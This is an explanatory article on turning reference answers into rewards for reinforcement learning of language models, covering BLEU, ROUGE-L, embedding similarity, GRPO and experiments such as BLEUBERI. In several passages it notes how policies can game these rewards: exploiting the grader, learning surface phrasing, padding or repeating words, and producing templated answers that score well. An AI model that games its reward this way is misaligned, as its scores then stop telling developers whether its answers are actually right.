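# Rewarding Free-Form Answers for Matching a Reference in Reinforcement Learning

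## How a reference answer becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving each output a numerical reward and shifting the program towards outputs that earn higher rewards. Developers of language models (programs that generate text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time) have had their clearest successes with it in mathematics and programming, where a short script can check an answer by comparing a final number with the known one or running code against tests. No such script exists for an essay, a piece of medical advice or a translation. One alternative is to get an answer from an expert or a stronger model and reward the model in training for agreeing with it. Researchers in machine translation tried this in the 2010s, and others took it up again around 2025 for general questions.

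### The policy, its answers and the reference

The model being trained is usually called the policy. Given a question x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer, written π(y | x). The policy generates an answer by drawing tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. The reward is a single number for a finished answer. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) treats each word as an action and gives the reward only when the sentence is complete. In the simplest version, therefore, every word in a sentence receives the same credit or blame.

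The reference a is an answer to x from an expert or another model. A reference-based reward r(x, a, y) is any training reward that comes from comparing y with a. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2025) made its references from 638,000 college-level multiple-choice exam questions by deleting the wrong options and keeping the right one. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) drew 50,000 prompts from an existing training set; people had written 45.2% of the references, and language models had written the rest.

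Many questions have a right answer that can take too many forms for a rule-based checker to recognise. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify, and the share was 45.4% for questions from many subjects. The references in their school mathematics tests averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the level, against one word in GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems. Translation also has this problem, since a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations that differ in word choice or order, as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues observed in *BLEU* (2002).

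Essays are harder still, because people disagree about what makes one good. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, name coherence, fluency and informativeness as qualities that discrete rules capture badly. Medical advice has both problems, since it contains facts that can be wrong and judgements about what to stress and what to leave out. In February 2026, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* still listed creative writing and brainstorming as an open challenge for reinforcement learning, because there is nothing to verify them against.

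The main alternative to a reference is a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores an answer without a reference. Su and colleagues argue that a reference makes judging easier because much of the work becomes comparing the two answers. Without one, they say, checking an answer is as hard as finding its first mistake.

### From a reward to a change in the policy

Training aims at the highest average reward over the answers that the policy produces. For one question that average is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y | x) times r(x, a, y). Only π depends on the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the gradient ∇π equals π times ∇ log π. The direction in which the average reward J rises fastest is therefore

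∇J = E[ r(x, a, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where E is the average over answers sampled from the policy. The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that makes the answer y more probable, and the reward sets how far to move that way. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, but a few samples give an estimate. The derivative of r appears nowhere in the formula, so r can be any procedure that returns a number. A word count will do, and so will another model's verdict. This is why such different measures of agreement can all serve as rewards.

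If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the formula pushes up every sampled answer that scores above zero, and merely pushes the better ones further. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that an answer below the baseline becomes less probable. The most common recipe at present is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of answers to one question, each answer receives its reward, and the group advantage of answer i is

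Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage replaces the raw reward in the gradient, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The standard deviation is computed by dividing by the full group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). If one of four answers has reward 1 and the other three have reward 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the rewarded answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question, while Li and colleagues sampled four. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it penalizes the policy more the further it moves from its starting point.

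Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the group advantages unchanged. A reference-based score can therefore train a policy well even if its absolute values mean little, provided it ranks the answers correctly with sensible gaps between them.

The division also magnifies rare successes. If one answer in 64 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 7.9, whereas in an evenly split group each rewarded answer gets +1. The rare answer's advantage is just as large if its reward was a mistake. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favours questions on which the answers vary little in correctness, and that some researchers have proposed dropping it. Dropping it weakens the signal from questions that the policy almost always fails and occasionally gets right.

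Fine-tuning on references is the older and simpler use of the same data. It skips sampling and raises the probability of the reference text itself:

maximise Σ log π(a | x) = Σ Σₜ log π(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The outer sum runs over the question–reference pairs and the inner one over the tokens of each reference. *DeepSeekMath* uses one gradient formula for fine-tuning and GRPO, in which every token contributes ∇ log π times a coefficient. In fine-tuning, the text comes from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1, whereas in GRPO the policy generates the text and the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative. A reference in reinforcement learning therefore affects the update only through the score, not as text to reproduce.

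### Measures of agreement

Overlap scores count shared words or word sequences. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues designed for ranking translation systems. It works with n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as the reference contains it. Papineni and colleagues show why the ceiling is necessary with a candidate translation that consists of the word "the" seven times. Every word of it occurs in the reference "The cat is on the mat", yet under the ceiling the precision is 2/7. The full score is

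BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if |y| > |a|, and e^(1 − |a|/|y|) otherwise

where |y| and |a| are the lengths of answer and reference in words. The factor BP, the brevity penalty, stops very short answers from winning on precision alone. The two-word candidate "of the" has perfect one-word and two-word precision against a 16-word reference that contains the phrase, but its brevity penalty is e^(−7), less than a thousandth.

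BLEU was designed for averages over hundreds of sentences. The BLEU paper warns that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgement, and gives the example of a system that produces "East Asian economy" when all the references happen to read "economy of East Asia". It accepts this because such accidents cancel out when whole systems are compared. But a training reward has to score one answer at a time, and a single answer often shares no four-word sequence with its reference, which makes its BLEU score zero. People who use BLEU as a reward therefore smooth the counts. Wu and colleagues, for instance, start every n-gram count at 1.

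ROUGE-L comes from the evaluation of summaries, and Lin, in *ROUGE*, published it in 2004. It rests on the longest common subsequence, or LCS, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the LCS by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the answer gives precision. Weighting the two equally produces the version known as F1:

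ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × LCS(a, y) / (|a| + |y|)

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, even though it reverses the event. Summarisation contests of the time used recall alone, which would be a poor choice for a reward because adding words to an answer never lowers recall.

Embedding similarity tries to get past the wording. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. With u and v as the vectors of the answer and the reference, the cosine similarity is

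cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers usually reshape it before training on it. *Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment* (2026) maps it linearly onto the range from 0 to 1 and adds it to a separate reward for exact scores. Used alone, that map would make no difference under GRPO, because it drops out of the advantage; it matters only for the balance between the two rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a threshold τ instead. A similarity s at or below τ earns nothing, and a higher one earns (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so with τ at 0.6 a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.5. This does alter training, since it erases the differences among weak answers. The stated attraction of the method is that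 paraphrases count as equally valid, which holds only so far as the embedding model really gives them the same vector.

A learned metric replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a quality rating from the reference and the answer. For example, Li and colleagues trained a small model on 19,000 examples with ratings from 1 to 5. A model verifier is a language model that judges whether the answer agrees with the reference and outputs its verdict as 0 or 1. Su and colleagues also use a softer variant, which outputs the probability the model gives to that verdict.

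OpenAI and Microsoft sell reinforcement fine-tuning as a service, and their documentation lists BLEU and ROUGE as graders that compare an answer with a reference. OpenAI also offers graders that prompt a separate model, and it allows cosine similarity only for evaluation.

### Why leaves look green

Suppose the policy is asked why leaves look green and produces two answers. The reference is "Leaves look green because chlorophyll reflects green light", which is eight words long.

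One answer is "Leaves look green because chlorophyll absorbs green light". It gets the physics backwards, but seven of its eight words match the eight-word reference in order, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 2 × 7 / (8 + 8) = 0.875.

The other is "Their pigment absorbs red and blue wavelengths but sends green back". It is correct and arguably more informative than the reference. Only one of its eleven words, "green", matches, so its score is 2 × 1 / (8 + 11) ≈ 0.105.

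BLEU does no better, giving the false answer 0.595 and the correct answer zero before smoothing. The false answer has n-gram precisions of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5 and no brevity penalty, while the correct answer shares no two-word run with the reference. If these two answers formed a GRPO group, the false answer would have an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1, so the update would make the false answer more probable and the correct one less probable.

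A false positive is a wrong or empty answer that the reward marks as right, and a false negative is a correct answer that it marks as wrong. When the reward is 0 or 1, 1 marks an answer as right and 0 marks it as wrong. With a graded score under GRPO, an answer is marked as right if it scores above its group's average and wrong if it scores below.

The two errors need different remedies because adding references can raise the score of a correct answer with unusual wording but can't lower the score of a wrong one. This follows from Lin's rule for several references, which takes the best score over them. If a second expert adds the reference "Their pigment absorbs red and blue light and reflects green", the correct answer shares seven words in order with a ten-word reference, and its score rises from 0.105 to 14/21, or 0.667. The false answer keeps its 0.875 from the original reference and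 still scores higher.

The leaf example is invented and shows only that such errors are possible. How often they occur depends on the questions, the references and, above all, the measure. BLEU's designers argued that errors on single sentences cancel out over many sentences. This partly applies to training, because a policy also learns from thousands of questions, but only random errors cancel out. If a particular kind of wrong answer raises a policy's score, the policy will drift towards giving that kind of answer.

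### Five approaches and their disagreements

Researchers have built rewards from references in five main ways:

- Counting shared words, with an overlap score such as BLEU or ROUGE-L.
- Measuring similarity of meaning, with embeddings or a learned metric.
- Asking a model verifier whether the answer agrees with the reference.
- Rewarding the probability that the policy itself gives to the reference after its own reasoning, which is a likelihood reward and needs no outside judge.
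- Turning the reference into a list of checks, for instance on the facts an answer must contain, and scoring the answer by how many it passes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such method, which writes a separate rubric for each question from expert answers or other strong references.

These ways of turning a reference answer into a reward still compete. In January 2026, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* compared its own checks, drawn from references, with a BLEU reward, a likelihood reward and checklist rubrics.

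Chang and colleagues list the standing objections before defending BLEU. Good references for open-ended tasks can cost more than human preference judgements, many instructions have no single right answer, one reference may not cover everything that makes a response good, and word-matching scores are easy to game. Each approach answers some of these objections better than others. Defenders of the approaches disagree on whether a rising score in training means better answers, and on how often the reward punishes correct answers that differ from the reference. A policy might also learn the reference's phrasing, length and layout while the content of its answers stays the same, or learn mistakes from a wrong or incomplete reference. It is unclear how much the procedure adds over plain fine-tuning on the same references, which is cheaper. And if the reward measures only agreement with the reference,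 the reference itself usually gets the best possible score, so it is not obvious how a policy could become better than whoever wrote it.

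## The case for counting shared words

In their NeurIPS 2025 paper *BLEUBERI*, Chang and colleagues argue that overlap with the reference can effectively replace a reward model and takes little compute, provided the references are good and the policy is a capable modern model. They concede that researchers have long considered BLEU inadequate for open-ended text. Counting shared words also looks like the weakest of the five approaches, since it scored a false answer about leaves far above a true one.

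A good reference follows the instruction, has the right format and language, and gets the facts right. An answer that fails on any of these will usually share fewer word sequences with it. To work as a reward, BLEU only has to rank the policy's answers roughly correctly. This is easier when the model hasn't yet learnt to follow instructions, because many of its answers then differ in more than wording.

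Counting shared words also takes fewer resources than using a reward model. Training a reward model takes a large collection of human preference judgements, and using one means running a second large network on every answer. Chang and colleagues timed a reward model with 8 billion parameters at 0.0393 seconds per example, compared with 0.0008 seconds for a fast implementation of BLEU and 0.0048 for the slower one they used in training. References cost money too, but not much. Answers to 50,000 prompts cost $237 from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $23 from DeepSeek-V3.

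### Agreement with human choices

Before training, Chang and colleagues checked whether BLEU gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for one. They dropped ties, very short texts and texts above 512 tokens, and sampled 900 pairs of answers. Strong commercial models wrote references for the prompts. Some models refused some prompts, and removing those prompts left 889 pairs. They took the answer with the higher BLEU score in each pair as the predicted winner.

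With five references, BLEU's choice matched the user's in 74.2% of pairs. Guessing would get 50%, and always choosing the longer answer got 65.1%. The reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%. For a larger one with 27 billion, the paper gives 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the section that reports the study. The higher figure seems likelier because it appears with the other results, but nothing in the paper settles it. BLEU therefore trails the larger model by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gap could easily be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't.

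The length baseline alone closes more than half of the gap in agreement between guessing and BLEU. Some of BLEU's agreement may also come from length. The references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were on average 1.6 times as long as the answers being scored, and when both answers are shorter than the reference, the brevity penalty favours the longer one. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Chang and colleagues tested the brevity penalty and the n-gram precision separately, and neither came close to the full score's agreement.

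References much longer than the answers lower agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google model, wrote references 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement fell to 69.5%. Across the reference models, the gap in length between references and answers had a correlation of −0.78 with agreement. Chang and colleagues suspect that unmatched n-grams accumulate in long texts and obscure the signal. The brevity penalty may be another cause. With a 160-word reference, it multiplies the score of a 120-word answer by 1.3 relative to that of a 100-word answer. With a 450-word reference the factor is 2.1, so a difference of 20 words can outweigh a large difference in content.

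Agreement rose as they added references, up to five. With several references, an n-gram earns credit if any of them contains it, and the brevity penalty uses the one closest in length. They added the references in a fixed order, starting with Gemini's and reaching Claude's only fourth, so the rise reflects both more references and better ones. A single reference from Claude or from OpenAI's GPT-4o already gave over 72% agreement, about two points less than all five together.

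Two of their examples show what BLEU picks up. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. Like the reference, the answer that users preferred had a heading for each language and gave the figure 6.1 billion. It scored 0.18, against 0.10 for the other answer. Another prompt asked whether some investment advice was fraudulent and required a reply in JSON, a structured data format. Both answers correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON, and it scored 8.7 out of 100, against 2.7 for the other. All of these scores are low in absolute terms, but the better answer scored higher in both cases.

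ROUGE-L and BERTScore, a learned metric that compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. Averaging the scores from BLEU and a reward model, after putting them on a common scale, did better than either alone. This suggests that the two scores depend on different features of an answer.

Chang and colleagues sorted about 18,000 Chatbot Arena pairs into six areas and scored them against Claude's references. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code, but did poorly in mathematics and reasoning, which made up about a sixth of the pairs. They attribute this to the many ways of writing the same mathematics. For example, 1/2, 0.5 and "one half" are unrelated strings that represent the same number. The program that splits texts into words before counting may add to the problem, because it works poorly on equations and on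 languages that don't put spaces between words.

### Training on the prompts with the lowest scores

Most of the 50,000 prompts in their training pool involve writing, because BLEU had agreed well with users on writing tasks. This choice favours BLEU in the test. The untrained policy then answered every prompt, and they kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

This selection mattered a great deal. In a smaller experiment, they trained Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000 prompts. Its average over four benchmarks was 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones, 38.8 on those of medium difficulty and 33.4 on the easiest, compared with 34.3 for the untrained model. Training on the easiest prompts therefore left the model slightly worse, although the paper states that BLEU training improved on the base model in every one of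 these set-ups. This is probably because the answers of a model that already matches its references well differ mainly in wording, so the reward selects for wording.

A low score doesn't prove that a prompt was hard for the policy, because good answers to it may vary a lot. Chang and colleagues can't tell the two cases apart, but the benchmark results suggest that real failures were common enough among the 5,000 for the reward to be useful. In one of their examples, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B responds to a request for headlines about bio-energy with a programming exercise and some stray Korean.

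They trained three models with GRPO for one pass over the 5,000 prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt. The two Qwen models went straight into reinforcement learning, but Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had probably seen too little instruction data, so they first fine-tuned it on the whole pool. In separate runs, they rewarded each model with either BLEU against one reference per prompt or the score from the 8-billion-parameter reward model. They also trained the Qwen models with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, because other researchers had found that random rewards could improve some Qwen models' performance at mathematics, and a gain in the BLEU runs might therefore not have come from BLEU.

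The benchmarks contain between 80 and 1,024 prompts each, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the answers. The averages over all four, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Policy | Before training | Random rewards | Reward model | BLEU | Developer's own tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | not run | 31.6 | 32.2 | 40.1 |

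Random rewards had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B and made Qwen2.5-3B worse, so the gains depended on what was rewarded. BLEU produced about 90% of the reward model's gain on Qwen2.5-7B, 60% on Qwen2.5-3B, and slightly over 100% on Llama. On Qwen2.5-7B, the whole gap comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations, where the reward model scored 76.8 and BLEU scored 70.8. The two were within a point of each other on the other three benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the same references for as many steps also came close to both methods.

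Choosing the training prompts by their BLEU scores might have put the reward model at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the reward model on the 5,000 prompts where it had given the lowest scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.8, almost unchanged, and the other two models did somewhat worse, so the comparison seems fair in this respect.

Training against a single reference didn't appear to hurt scores on creative writing, where one would expect it to do the most damage. On the creative tasks of one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.3 before training, 66.7 after training with BLEU, and 67.2 after training with the reward model. The smaller Qwen model scored about three points lower with BLEU than with the reward model, and Llama scored three points higher.

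A reward's agreement with human choices seems to be at best a rough guide to whether it will train a better policy. Across five models that wrote references, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between BLEU's agreement with users and the benchmark average of the policy trained on those references, though five cases are weak evidence. Combining BLEU with the reward model agreed with users more often than either alone, but the resulting policy averaged 43.9 on the 1,000 hardest prompts, against 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone. Training with five references gave 44.2, lower than training with the single reference that came with each prompt. These differences are small and may be noise.

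The grader, GPT-4.1 mini, may also be biased toward some of the references. More than a quarter of the prompts in the pool came from a collection of conversations with GPT-4, and GPT-4's answers served as their references. Both models are from OpenAI, so the grader may score answers higher when they resemble GPT-4's. The reward model had no such connection to the references, so this bias would favor BLEU in the comparison.

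### Checks on facts and by human readers

Two further tests don't depend on that grader. VeriScore is an automatic method that uses one language model to split an answer into checkable claims and another to compare each claim with Google search results. If an answer contains C claims, of which S have support, then

precision P = S / C, recall R = min(S / K, 1), score = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the median number of claims in answers to that set of questions. Chang and colleagues applied it to the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. On 100 questions that call for long factual answers, the BLEU-trained policy scored 89.0 and the one trained with the reward model 87.0. On 100 history questions the scores were 54.2 and 50.5. On 200 short questions about current facts the two tied at about 60.6, because the BLEU-trained policy made fewer unsupported claims but also fewer claims overall. Its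 precision was higher on all three sets, by between three and eight points.

This is modest evidence that BLEU doesn't reward superficial resemblance to the reference. However, VeriScore checks individual claims, not whether the answer is right. Asked for the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained policy named Kane Tanaka and described her as still alive in October 2023. VeriScore rejected that claim but gave credit for statements that she had lived through both world wars. Adding safe background can therefore raise an answer's score considerably.

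For the human comparison, two annotators read 120 pairs of answers, 30 from each benchmark, without knowing which policy had produced which answer. Both had co-authored the paper, but they had not set up the task or seen any outputs before. Chang and colleagues removed stock openings such as "Certainly!" because these would have revealed which policy produced each answer. One annotator found the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. On the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

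Those percentages count every tie as a win for BLEU. The policy trained with the reward model won 39 pairs outright with one annotator and 57 with the other, or 96 of the 240 votes. On 57 pairs, at least one annotator called a tie, so at least 57 votes were ties and the BLEU-trained policy had at most 87 outright wins. The policy trained with the reward model therefore did slightly better, but chance could easily produce that margin. The votes are consistent with the two policies being about equally good, but 120 pairs and two annotators who often disagreed are too little evidence to establish this with any precision.

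### What made the difference, according to its defenders

Earlier attempts to train on BLEU had suffered from unstable training and worse output. Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger base models, high-quality references from language models, and better training algorithms. Their experiments support the explanation about references, since those from weak models agreed much less with human choices. Llama needed fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that the base model must already be capable, but the same fine-tuning made the Qwen models worse. The explanation about algorithms is a guess, because every reinforcement learning run in the paper used GRPO.

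They also report that when they made Qwen2.5-7B reason before answering and scored only the final answer with BLEU, its average fell from 45.3 to 38.6. On the harder of two sets of difficult user questions, it fell from 13.3 to 2.7. They cite other work in which step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. The case for BLEU therefore applies to models that answer directly, but developers have since built the strongest models around reasoning.

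The paper acknowledges that its experiments covered models of only two sizes, roughly 3 billion and 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a moderate amount of data and little tuning of the settings. It studies BLEU in depth but hardly examines other overlap scores. According to the paper, the method will probably be sensitive to the quality of the references and weak wherever correct answers vary a lot in wording, such as in mathematics and multilingual tasks.

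### Objections and tests in 2026

Work from 2026 is mostly unfavourable to BLEU, but none of the three examples here repeats the 2025 experiment. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and authors' replies to them, rejects BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores on principle because they reduce quality to surface token matching. It instead uses a learned metric called POLAR, which still compares the output with a reference. Chang and colleagues had already accepted most of this objection, disputing only that it prevents BLEU from being useful in training.

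*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends BLEU only for tasks with several diverse references and little variety among good answers, because with one reference, even excellent open-ended answers often score close to zero. Low scores alone do no harm under GRPO, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can. If eight answers all score between 0.01 and 0.02, the division turns tiny, perhaps accidental differences into advantages as large as those in a group whose answers really differ in quality. Selecting the prompts with the lowest BLEU scores ought to make such groups more common, which makes the benchmark gains from BLEU training more surprising than they first appear. Chang and colleagues don't measure how often such groups occurred.

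*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* comes closest to a direct test. It compares several rewards for translation between Tibetan and Chinese, using the same model, data and settings. The best reward combined embedding similarity with a check that the output was in the right language. BLEU with the same language check reached a semantic similarity of 0.6375, and adding embedding similarity lowered this to 0.6175. BLEU and embedding similarity without the language check reached only 0.2312.

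This result is weaker evidence against BLEU as a general-purpose reward than it seems. The evaluation measured semantic similarity, which is nearly what the winning reward measures, so a policy trained on embeddings had an advantage. Chinese is also written without spaces between words, and Chang and colleagues had warned that BLEU handles such languages poorly. Human ratings of the translations would be much better evidence.

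### What fine-tuning services offer

The "text similarity" grader in OpenAI's *Graders* offers BLEU, ROUGE, GLEU (a variant of BLEU), METEOR (another overlap score from machine translation) and fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling. The documentation recommends it for open-ended text, for example when experts have written reference answers in paragraphs. Microsoft offers the same list, and Seekr, a smaller service that trains with GRPO, offers BLEU and ROUGE, according to its *Reinforcement tuning* documentation. The availability of these graders is not evidence that the reward works, since a grader takes little effort to include.

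In its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI recommends the method for unambiguous tasks and advises customers to check whether experts working independently reach the same answer. Experts who write paragraphs will rarely choose the same words even when they agree, so a customer who follows this advice would use overlap scores for fairly standard answers, where the objections to those scores are weakest.

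An example in Microsoft's documentation averages an answer's BLEU score against a reference summary with a stricter check, which gives 1 if the answer matches a given label exactly and 0 otherwise. A match raises the average by 0.5, while the difference between the two answers about the world's population, 0.18 against 0.10, would raise it by 0.04. BLEU therefore mostly ranks answers that have the same label, and an error in it can do little damage. Chang and colleagues relied on it much more heavily.

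Microsoft's service is for reasoning models, and BLEU did badly at training such models in the experiments, though these tested only one small model. Microsoft also advises customers to compare the average reward on training and validation data, and to treat a large gap as a sign that the model is exploiting the grader. With an overlap score, this check may miss the problem, because the same grader scores both datasets and a habit that earns extra word matches could raise both averages. Having experts evaluate the answers as well, as OpenAI suggests, is a better safeguard.

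OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

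## The case for measuring similarity of meaning

Overlap scores put the correct answer about leaves below the false one because the correct answer used different words from the reference. Supporters of similarity rewards want a paraphrase to get the same reward as the reference wording. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) made this case for translation and added that BLEU is hard to learn from. A translation full of good synonyms scores almost nothing, and many different translations get the same score, so the policy can't improve in small steps. A similarity score varies continuously and gives partial credit.

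Their score represents each sentence by the average of the vectors of its word pieces and takes the cosine of the two averages. They trained the vectors on 16.77 million pairs of paraphrases, so that a sentence ends up closer to its paraphrase than to other sentences. In early trials with this score alone, the policy learned to write long sentences, often by repeating words. They therefore multiplied the similarity by a penalty for any difference in length:

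score = e^(0.25 × (1 − max(|a|, |y|) / min(|a|, |y|))) × cos(u, v)

Wieting and colleagues used a close relative of reinforcement learning to train models to translate Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. Their similarity score falls by 22% when a translation is twice as long as the reference. Training on similarity raised BLEU more than training on BLEU itself did. For German, BLEU rose from 27.52 to 28.56 with similarity training and to 27.92 with BLEU training. Translators rated 200 sentences per language and scored the similarity-trained models highest for every language except Turkish, where the translations often repeated themselves. Wieting and colleagues suspect that the method needs a starting model of some minimum quality, since the Turkish one was the weakest.

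Averaging word vectors ignores word order. "The gunman killed police" has the same average as the reference "police killed the gunman", so their similarity is 1, while ROUGE-L gives 0.5. Newer embedding models represent each word in context and don't have this flaw.

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, tested the argument about partial credit on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with short tasks such as naming the mixture of two colours. When only exactly correct answers earned a reward of 1, the reward stayed near zero because GPT-2 almost never produced one. A plain cosine reward climbed, but the paper reports only training curves, and a rising cosine doesn't show how many answers became correct. When the task was to turn a happy sentence into an unhappy one, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the outputs lost nearly all their variety.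 Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated answers can score well, especially in long texts.

### Similarity above a threshold

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* applies the idea to Tibetan, which has little training text. A short round of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples first teaches Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to produce usable output. GRPO then trains the model on the remaining data, about 90,000 sentence pairs for translation, with eight attempts per prompt.

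The embedding model learned from pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The reward combines R_sim, the cosine similarity to the reference rescaled above a threshold τ, with a language check:

R = 1.5 × R_sim + R_lang

The threshold τ corresponds to the quality that the first round of fine-tuning achieved, so the policy gets no reward for similarity it could already reach. R_lang is 1 if the output stays in the right language and 0 if it mixes languages. Without this check, a policy could score well while leaving part of a sentence untranslated, because the embedding model places a Tibetan sentence close to its Chinese translation. The weights make the check a soft constraint, though the paper treats it as a hard one. An answer in mixed languages still scores higher than one entirely in the right language if its R_sim is more than two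 thirds of a point higher.

The main comparison is with a model fine-tuned on all the same references. Besides the usual scores, the comparison includes GPT-5.2's preferences between the two models' outputs, made without seeing the reference. It also includes CMRC, a Chinese reading test, to measure how much general ability the models kept after training.

| Task and measure | Fine-tuning on references | Similarity reward |
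|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Translation: similarity | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Translation: CMRC average | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Headlines: similarity | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Headlines: CMRC average | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat GRPO at translation, even on similarity, which was GRPO's reward. GRPO did raise similarity from 0.56, but it made one pass over the data with a learning rate 40 times lower than that of fine-tuning, which made three passes, so the gap may reflect how little GRPO trained the policy. The results for writing headlines better fit the case for measuring similarity of meaning. A news story can have many good headlines, and GPT-5.2 preferred the GRPO policy to the one fine-tuned to reproduce a single reference headline.

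The similarity reward also preserved more of the model's general ability than fine-tuning did, though "near-zero forgetting" overstates the result. On Chinese passages from CMRC, the average negative log-probability per token, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 2.61 to 2.85 after reinforcement learning and to 3.25 after fine-tuning. When both translation models were then given 1,000 headline examples, the one trained on similarity reached a similarity of 0.57, against 0.55 for the other, with almost identical ROUGE-L.

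### Why long answers look alike

An embedding model compresses an answer into one vector, and much of that vector reflects the topic. Answers to the same question share a topic, so their similarity to the reference is high whether they are right or wrong. One false sentence in a ten-sentence answer changes the vector very little. GRPO then magnifies these small, partly accidental differences in similarity.

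Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, met this problem when they trained a model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Cosine similarity was high among explanations in general. They therefore computed the average vector m of a random sample of texts from their data and subtracted the answer's similarity to it:

r = 4 × [cos(u, v) − cos(u, m)]

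Suppose a vague explanation has a similarity of 0.80 to the reference and 0.75 to the average, while a specific one has 0.85 and 0.65. Their similarities to the reference differ by only 0.05, but their rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, so an answer that only sounds like an explanation gets little reward.

Three language models then judged pairs of explanations, and Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The similarity-trained policy got 1554, against 1507 with ROUGE-L as the reward and 1481 with a language model's verdict. On the usual Elo scale, the 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons. Adding ROUGE-L to the similarity reward lowered the rating slightly, to 1542. All three policies answered about 58% of a set of reasoning questions correctly, unsurprisingly, because every run also rewarded the right final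 choice. The advantage is therefore in the explanations, and no human readers checked it.

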